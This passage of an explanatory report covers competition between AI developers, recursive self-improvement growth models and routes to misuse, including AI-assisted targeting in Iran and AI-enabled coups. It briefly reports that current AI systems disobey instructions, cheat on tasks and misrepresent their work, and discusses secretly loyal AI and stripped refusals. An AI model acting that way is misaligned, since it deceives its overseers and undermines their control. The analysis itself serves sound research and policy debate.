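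Gan presents these percentages as illustrations. He assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest high enough to produce that result. The large role of the contest is therefore partly a result of his assumptions. The common rule is also extreme, since spending 0.06% of computing power on capability research is close to stopping it. The version with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine, but it still leaves a 47% risk.

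Gan compares a rule that one laboratory adopts alone with the same rule applied to every laboratory. In the first case, the laboratory's rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone.

In Gan's model, the White House accord leaves the incentive to race unchanged because it sets no limit on speed. Its audits could still help if they led to more safety work. If every laboratory used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the laboratories didn't respond by racing harder. With a common rule on speed as well, the risk would be 4%.

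In Gan's model, the contest also ends if every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, because nobody can then get ahead. But real companies publish late and selectively, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### An experiment with people

All these models assume that people respond to incentives in a particular way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

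In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

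Unsafe choices also carried a risk, but only for a player who won or tied. A setback would wipe out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The results did not support the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. People who took bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to play Unsafe. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other groups (about a third of a standard deviation).

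The rival's last choice mattered more. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. This makes sense in the game because they can't catch up by matching the rival's speed, and the prize is worth far more than the rewards in each round. A player who expects to lose also has little to fear from a setback, since only winners can suffer one.

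The study's title emphasizes falling behind more than the data support. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about a quarter. That result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe move, a lead slightly increased the estimated odds of an unsafe choice. The finding about copying a rival held up much better, though the researchers had not planned either analysis in advance.

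Every participant was in a race, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have behaved without one. Unsafe play also paid better in each round, whatever the rival did. The study supports the narrower claim that one competitor's risk-taking can lead another to take risks, even when the risk is high and falls on the person taking it. The heads of AI companies may behave differently, because they have far more than £2 at stake and answer to boards and regulators.

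### Where the models may be wrong

Customers often want safety, although most of these models treat it as a pure cost. A coding assistant that deletes files, for example, is a bad product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this point about AI companies and concludes that fierce competition should lead them to spend considerably on safety for many types of accident. The same paper argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes. Customers can't see whether an AI model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one, so they won't pay extra to avoid it. Competition could therefore make AI more reliable in daily use while weakening protection against the worst outcomes.

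Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster hurts every team equally, as Bova and colleagues point out. In practice, the team that causes it may suffer most. Suppose a team gets 0.2 instead of 0 when a rival causes the disaster. The runner-up then has more reason to stay behind. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to about 0.57, and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to a still high 43%.

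An accident involving a self-driving car can hurt its maker more than rival companies. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors left the robotaxi business the next year, while its rival Waymo kept operating. But the prospect of ruin doesn't always make a company careful. Boeing had strong reasons to fear a crash when it developed the 737 MAX, yet it made serious safety mistakes while hurrying to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Two crashes killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation in 2020 listed the pressure to keep up with Airbus among the causes.

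Even these cases involve accidents that a company can survive and for which a court can set damages. If an AI disaster destroyed the developer along with everyone else, the developer would suffer no more than its rivals, and the original assumption would be about right.

A single dominant developer would have nobody to race, which makes it look attractive in the models, but they leave out what else it could do with its position. A company far ahead could charge what it liked, and nothing would force it to use its lead to work on safety. It might also turn economic dominance into political power. Fudenberg and Koh note the related criticism that government-backed pacing could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. Merging laboratories might reduce the risk of a rushed accident, but it would make it much more important who controls the result.

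### Safety work cut and kept

Some direct evidence comes from AI companies, though much of it is from anonymous or departing staff. OpenAI has had the most public warnings. In July 2023 it set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%.

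OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had days to examine new models, when they had previously had months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster.

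Automation could explain part of that change. A shorter test isn't necessarily worse, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is. But the people who complained in 2024 had done the safety work themselves and thought they had too little time or computing power.

Google's response to ChatGPT fits the models more closely, because its rival moved first. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products. Google launched its chatbot, Bard, that March, even though two of the company's reviewers had tried to stop the launch, according to a later report in the same newspaper.

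Companies have also kept up safety work when it delayed their products. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. The company gave up a chance to be first, and its delay did not hold back the industry. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude commercially the following March, explaining that its model was by then less far ahead of publicly available ones.

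Together, these cases make it likely that competition has shortened some safety work, but they don't show how much danger this added. None of the rushed releases caused a catastrophe, and nobody knows what longer testing would have found.

### A race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice. If a leading company shows that a safety measure is workable, customers, employees and governments will ask its rivals why they don't have it. He calls this a "race to the top".

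Safety frameworks are the best example of developers copying a rival's safety work. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments deserve some of the credit because they were pressing companies for such policies at the time, but rivals did copy an idea that Anthropic had helped to establish.

Rivals that copied a demanding safety measure are much harder to find. A framework places little burden on a company until it forces the company to delay a model. Anthropic's promise to stop training, which it dropped in February 2026, was the most demanding part of the example it had set, and rivals did not copy that part.

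Models differ on whether rivals would follow a company that actually slowed down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they should, if the commitment is credible, because a safer leader puts less pressure on them to race. In Gan's model, rivals only partly match the slowdown, and they may even speed up in response to a small one if the prize is modest compared with what each company already stands to keep. Neither result helps much if the company can withdraw its commitment when it starts to lose.

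The models also support Mowshowitz's objection that a company must race in order to lead. A safety-minded company that joins the race adds a competitor, and extra competitors usually raise the risk. It does good overall only if the improvement its example brings to the others' behaviour outweighs the harm of speeding them up. Anthropic's supporters can point to the frameworks, while its critics can point to the speed of the race since 2023, with Anthropic among the leaders.

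A leading company's example may matter most when it supports binding rules. A firm that wouldn't slow down alone can sincerely want a rule that slows everyone. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may back regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. This would explain why competing executives endorsed pacing AI development in September 2026, although the endorsement required no sacrifice from them.

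## What recursive self-improvement is and when it would speed up

A speed limit on AI development matters most if AI could speed up its own development. The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument that it would. Economists have since built a growth model of the process, in which AI can keep building better AI forever while progress keeps slowing.

### Good's argument

According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and Good first described how this could happen in 1959. In a later version, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the potential of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was made, and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He expected an explosion in science to follow.

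The version that people usually quote comes from his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

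Good concluded that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. People who repeat the argument often leave out that condition.

The third step is fairly secure. If the machine designs machines better than the people who built it, it should be able to improve on their work, including itself. The one gap is that Good compares the machine with a single person, but large organisations build frontier models. A machine could outperform each employee of a laboratory without outperforming the laboratory as a whole, although running many copies of it might make up the difference.

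The fourth step, from "can design better machines" to "explosion", needs much more support. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that it relies on repetition, in which the first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. Repetition alone isn't enough. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on a scale of ability, its successor adds a half, the next adds a quarter, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 2. The time each generation takes to build also matters. If each generation adds the same amount but takes twice as long to build as the last, improvement continues but keeps slowing down.

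When Good wrote "unquestionably", he was therefore assuming that the improvements would stay large enough and come quickly enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They find that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop depends on something that stays scarce.

### Four things that share the name

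People use "recursive self-improvement" for at least four processes, which differ in how much work they leave to people.

The most literal form of recursive self-improvement is a program that edits itself. An AI agent can take seconds to rewrite its own scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. Ord expects this loop to stall quickly if the model inside the scaffold stays the same. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine," a theoretical design from 2003, changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement, but it would need a complete description of itself, and there are mathematical limits on what it could prove.

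AI assisting human researchers is much more common. For years, developers have used automated tools to tune training settings and choose the layout of neural networks. They now also use AI for most of their programming. Google reports that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

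AI can also lead research under human direction. A person sets a goal, and the AI plans the work and carries it out. Claude does this in about a quarter of Anthropic's model research and development, up from 1% in March 2026. In another case, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

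The last process is a loop in which AI, without people, would decide what to try, then design, train, test and deploy its successor. There is no public evidence that any company has such a loop. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so people still have to step in. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

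Today's leading laboratories are therefore somewhere between assistance and AI-led research. How much of the work AI does, however, does not by itself determine how fast research goes. Progress could slow down even after a company handed all its research to AI, for the reasons that Good passed over, and it could begin to accelerate while people were still doing part of the work.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, classify the loops by what it is that improves. They borrow their terms from human evolution:

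- **Genetic:** AI improves the code and designs from which people or machines build later AI, including training algorithms and chips.
- **Memetic:** AI produces proofs, software, worked solutions and other data that later AI can learn from or look up. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games, while its design stayed fixed.
- **Cooperative:** AI agents specialise, which saves resources, and the group uses those resources to grow and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues think that groups of agents today gain more from working in parallel than from specialising.

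The memetic loop, in which a model improves its successor by generating training data, is easy to miss. A rule that covered only AI writing code for new AI would not apply to it.

### The growth model

Most analysts who want to know whether the loop would speed up adapt a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Chan and colleagues' version, A is the quality of AI software, for example the amount of useful work it does per unit of computing power. E is research effort. Software quality then improves at the rate

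dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to more research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent is usually below 1, because researchers working on the same problems at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls the duplication "stepping on toes" and the growing difficulty of finding ideas "fishing out". Chips are the standard example of fishing out, because keeping up their historical rate of improvement now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

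If a fixed number of people did all the research, fishing out would gradually slow progress. With β at 0.4, each doubling of software quality would take 32% longer than the last. Companies have avoided this slowdown by hiring, and staff numbers at the leading laboratories have more than doubled each year since late 2022.

Once AI does the research, better software increases the research effort. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A (its percentage increase per year) is proportional to A^(λ−β).

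Each doubling of A now adds AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, each takes 15% longer.

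| Doubling of software quality | Months needed if r = 1.5 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.4) | Months needed if r = 0.67 (λ = 0.4, β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Third | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| Sixth | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Tenth | 1.7 | 20.9 |
| All ten together | 35 | 121 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. This takes just under three years in the case with r above 1 and about ten years in the other. Both cases fit the first three steps of Good's argument, because AI does all the research and every generation improves on the last, but only the case with r above 1 leads to the intelligence explosion he described.

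### Why any acceleration must end

If every doubling took 13% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 46 months, and the hundredth would take about 17 seconds. Nobody who uses these models expects that to happen. At some point r has to fall below 1, because a chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second, most useful tasks need some minimum number of calculations, and some steps in research can't begin until others have finished.

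Ord traces the problem to what he calls generation time, the time it takes to build a better AI and put it to work. He illustrates it with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. This can happen only if generation time shrinks towards zero. If it can't get shorter than a week, only about 52 generations fit into a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one.

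A minimum generation time doesn't rule out acceleration, because each generation could bring a bigger improvement than the last. But Ord thinks it plausible that growth in an explosion would start at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI took over the work and the loop got shorter. Once the loop couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle at a fast but steady rate and then level off.

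No one knows where an intelligence explosion would level off. The limit might be the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or a lack of data about parts of the world that nobody has recorded. The explosion could therefore stop well short of perfect intelligence, but it could pass far beyond human ability before then, so knowing that it would end is not very reassuring.

### Estimates of r

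Researchers estimate r from the history of computing. When research effort and software quality both grow steadily, r is the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of effort.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several published estimates of r and adds a new one. Tom Houlden and Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, put r for computer vision at 1.2. Davidson and Daniel Eth gave a range of 1 to 4 without a central figure. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for several branches of AI, and Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated it from computer chess.

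| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Recent AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which favours acceleration, but four of the five ranges include values both above and below 1. Davidson and Houlden's range includes both cases worked out above, the one that speeds up and the one that slows down.

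Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to estimate how fast an explosion could be. Averaged over three branches of AI, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

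This depends on an unusually high λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas under the usual theory it would be twice as fast at most. With the same r but λ at 0.6, progress would take about three years to become ten times faster. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly.

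The estimates have other weaknesses, several of which Chan and colleagues describe themselves:

- Most of them measure how efficiently developers train AI. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently trained models run, and r may be different for that.
- Computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to better software may really have come from more chips, which would make r look too high.
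- Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, and the error could go either way.
- Most estimates cover only pre-training. They leave out gains from post-training and from better tools, which would make r look too low.

The forecast also extrapolates far beyond the data. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. AI models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day, so if they became as good as experts at the same running cost, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Either way, the estimate of λ comes from a period when AI companies employed thousands of people, and nobody knows whether it would hold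 for millions.

Ord gives no estimate of r and doubts that an estimate could show whether an explosion will happen. Returns measured over a few years can't prove or rule one out, since they may change later. Near the threshold, a small error would also reverse the forecast. He tentatively suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

Tadepalli also points out that the standard model describes a growing number of AI researchers whose intelligence stays the same. He gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. If a few brilliant researchers are worth more than any number of mediocre ones, gains in AI's intelligence could speed up research more than the model predicts.

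### The bottleneck objection

The basic model assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else runs short, but many sceptics think something would. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 of them instant. The project would still take 10 days, so it would run only ten times faster, and improving the AI further would not shorten it.

However, the share of work left to people can shrink. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If 10% of the work is left to people, one doubling reduces it to 4% and another to 1.6%, which raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 25 times and then to more than 60 times.

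Extra work on the automated tasks may also make up for a shortage elsewhere. For instance, a laboratory without time to design one clever experiment might run a thousand crude ones. If 90% of tasks are automated, AI labour is unlimited and one kind of work can replace another moderately well, Tadepalli's formulas allow about 370 times as much research. The simple arithmetic gives ten times, which is right only if every task is indispensable.

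But AI labour can't be unlimited, because every AI researcher needs computing power. If AI could do more tasks but didn't become more efficient, a company would only spread the same chips over more work. Tadepalli concludes that acceleration needs both a fast enough fall in the share of human-only work and a fast enough rise in efficiency. Each has its own version of r, with a central estimate of 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second. Both were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations use deliberately wide ranges for poorly known quantities. The firmer finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower r in 80% of the simulations.

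The estimate for human-only work is probably too optimistic because it assumes that tasks are hard for AI only when they take people a long time. Deciding which experiment to run may take an experienced researcher ten minutes and still be hard to automate.

Limited computing power could slow recursive self-improvement. Researchers test ideas by training models, and these experiments take far more computing power than training the final products. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a company added a million AI researchers but no chips, most of them would be waiting to run their experiments.

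How much this matters depends on whether experiments have to get bigger as models do. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied the question in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, if experiments do have to grow, a software-driven explosion is impossible on the limited data available. More efficient software wouldn't help, because it would make the final models bigger in the same proportion as it reduced the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. However, researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from small ones, and better researchers might need fewer experiments.

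Some evidence counts against relying on small experiments. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pre-training became about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones, so some of the most valuable improvements barely show up in a small test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the gap could instead exist because researchers expected to have more chips every year and so looked for methods that suit large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might find methods that suit small models. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

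**Slow experiments.** Training a frontier model can take three months or more, however capable the researchers, human or AI. In the accelerating example above, the sixth doubling takes exactly three months. To stay on schedule after that, a company would have to get more than one doubling from each training run, shorten the runs, or keep improving a model after its main training. All three are possible to some extent. Post-training already improves finished models, and more efficient methods can produce the same level of ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

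Hardware is slower still, because new chips need new factories. This is why most work on intelligence explosions concentrates on software.

AI research requires judgement about which problems are worth working on and whether a surprising result is real. AI learns fastest where a program can check its answers, and many research decisions can't be checked that way. Even in programming, the checks can be unreliable. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a well-known automated test.

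If AI improves only the parts of research that are easy to check, progress may come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI cuts what one of them uses to almost nothing. Training then takes about half as much computing power, and further work on that process can save almost nothing more. Progress slows down until AI can improve the other process.

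Genewein and colleagues call a deeper version of this difficulty the "evaluation problem". A loop needs a way to measure whether a new model is better than the old one, even when the new model is better than the people grading it. Without one, the loop may stall or produce models that are good only at passing tests. They also ask whether AI that learns mainly from human writing can form ideas that no human has had. They think a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

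There are signs that AI can overcome part of this. Genewein and colleagues point to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found faster ways to multiply matrices, a calculation AI models rely on heavily. So AI can go beyond what people know when a program can check its answers. Judgement may also be easier to learn than it looks. When Anthropic compared decisions in AI research, its Mythos Preview model chose better than human researchers 64% of the time, while its models from 2025 did so half the time. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project, and there is much less evidence that AI can choose projects well.

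Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger. A loop with a permanent bottleneck could still be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up stopped there, the same limit as in the bottleneck objection, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Governments and safety researchers would have one year to prepare for changes that would otherwise have taken ten, unless AI sped up their work by as much.

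## How racing and self-improving AI could increase misuse

Faster AI research would leave less time to stop people from misusing the results. Competition between developers could have the same effect. Together these claims form an argument with four premises:

1. As AI improves in general, it also gets better at things people can use to do harm.
2. Racing leaves developers less time to build safeguards.
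3. RSI leaves even less time, because new abilities arrive faster.
4. People who hold these systems, or manage to obtain them, can then do more harm than before.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in such an argument does not automatically support the other steps. In this argument, the evidence is strongest for the first premise and weakest for the third.

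### Objections to each premise

Developers can sometimes leave a harmful ability out, which would make the first premise false. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models then knew much less about the subject and were about as good at everything else. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. Hacking is also much harder to leave out than biology, because customers pay for models that write good software, and a model that can do that can usually find faults in software too.

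The second premise can hold even if some companies take their time, as Anthropic did when it paused general releases to improve its filters, because a criminal needs only one badly protected model. Rendall and colleagues apply the term "unilateralist's curse" to cases like this, in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model with weak filters. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. Racing increases this risk if it raises the 10% or adds a sixth developer.

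As for the third premise, AI that speeds up research could also speed up work on safeguards. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 12 months to develop after the first warning signs, and the countermeasures take nine. If RSI makes AI research four times as fast, the ability arrives in three months, so work on the countermeasures must go three times as fast to keep up. That may be possible for testing a filter, but it is much less likely for replacing old computers in thousands of hospitals.

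Sienicki and Sienicki call the difference between what AI can do and what people can do to understand and stop it the "capability–control gap". They add that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have had some margin. In the example above, the margin is three months, and it disappears once AI research is a third faster.

A company might try to make the fourth premise false by keeping its best models to itself. RSI could encourage this, since a company may gain more by using a model for research than by selling it. But spies can steal a model, and rivals can develop similar ones. The company or its government may also misuse it. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended, so making AI more obedient wouldn't help.

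### Criminals, terrorists and propagandists

Hacking provides the best evidence that outsiders could do more harm with better AI. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Those organisations used it to secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

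The Mythos case supports the first premise but partly counts against the second, because Anthropic held back a product during a close commercial race. But on June 9 the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This gave the selected organisations a head start of only about two months, which may not be enough time to protect everyone else. In 2017 attackers broke into Equifax, an American credit agency, through a flaw that it had not fixed even though a fix had been available for two months.

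Biological attacks face more obstacles than hacking. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo but harmed nobody because it had used a vaccine strain. With AI advice, the cult might have caught the mistake, but it would still have needed to obtain, grow and spread a deadly strain. Recursive self-improvement is a particular worry here because it could speed up the design of both pathogens and vaccines, but the vaccines would still take months to test on people.

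The link between racing and influence campaigns is weak. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that five covert campaigns, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, had used its models without gaining a meaningfully larger audience as a result. Models have become more persuasive since then, and Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kobi Hackenburg and others in which AI was more persuasive than expert humans. But propagandists can already download capable models for free, so slowing frontier development would do little to stop them.

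For misuse by outsiders, the commercial race is the more immediate concern because it affects which models they can get and how good the models' filters are. Recursive self-improvement would matter more if it produced new kinds of attack faster than anyone could prepare for them.

### States at war

A government can buy a model instead of stealing one or tricking its filters. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*, reports that the US government disclosed in a lawsuit that it had used AI from Elon Musk's company to enable strikes on Iran. Firms competing mainly for ordinary customers can therefore also supply an army.

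The war in Iran shows how AI can increase the scale of an attack. The United States and Israel began bombing on February 28, 2026, using the Maven Smart System, software powered by the US company Palantir that combines intelligence and recommends targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or more than one every 90 seconds. After a month the total was 13,000.

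One of the places hit on the first day was a girls' primary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the deaths at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts are slightly higher. The US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility, and the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November. Accounts of what went wrong differ:

- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision.
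- The Pentagon's inquiry reportedly blames outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).
- A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building and had not hit it by accident while attacking a military site next door. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its finding of "reasonable grounds" to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

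All three accounts could be true. An old file might have listed the school as a military building, Maven might have recommended it as a target for that reason, and an officer might have approved it without checking. Petraeus's point does little to rule out the AI as a cause, because a person who must approve targets at that speed may have no time to question them. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small".

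However, people can make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on protecting civilians, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He thinks AI can speed up that kind of error, and that checking the results afterwards matters most.

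The strike looks more like a reckless mistake than misuse, because nobody has yet shown that the US military knowingly used AI to attack a school. It still illustrates the fourth premise. If one target in a thousand is wrong, 13,000 strikes would hit about 13 wrong targets. If AI halved that error rate but let commanders strike four times as often, the number of mistakes would double.

An earlier campaign gives no reason to assume that AI reduces the error rate. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the US began its first experiments with AI targeting there. But the US government also relaxed its rules for strikes there in 2017, so AI may not have caused the increase.

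Neither racing nor RSI explains much of what happened in Minab. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had promised in January to secure American dominance with an "AI-first" strategy, so military rivalry may have encouraged the US armed forces to rely on AI. But Iran was not competing with the United States to build AI, and there is no sign that RSI played a part. The arms race would matter more in a war between the United States and China, where each side would fear being slower than the other to check its targets.

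The link to surveillance is weaker still. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people full-time to watch a population of 16 million. AI that can read messages and recognise faces could do much of that work with far fewer staff. But governments that want to watch their citizens will do so whether or not they are in a race, and today's AI is already good enough for much of that surveillance.

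### Using a lead to seize power

A developer or government could also use a lead in AI to take power in its own country. Coups usually depend on soldiers who obey orders and officials who keep the state running. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of people who might refuse. They also warn that someone could secretly train AI systems to be loyal to one person before a government or army adopts them.

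Recursive self-improvement is the main concern here, because people plotting a coup would need much better AI than the people trying to stop them. An ordinary lead of a few months is unlikely to be enough. A developer could train its models to refuse to help, but whoever controls the training could also remove the refusal.

Competition between companies may make a coup harder, because several companies with similar AI can keep each other in check. But a race between states may make one easier if it leads a government to put all its best AI into one secret project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay ahead, partly because a hostile state could use superintelligence to make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable but reply that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home.

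### How racing and self-improvement reinforce each other

Recursive self-improvement could make winning a race much more valuable. Suppose two laboratories are two months apart, and research becomes four times as fast once a laboratory's AI passes a certain level. By the time the second laboratory reaches that level, the first has worked at the higher speed for two months, so its lead has grown from two months' worth of progress at the old pace to eight.

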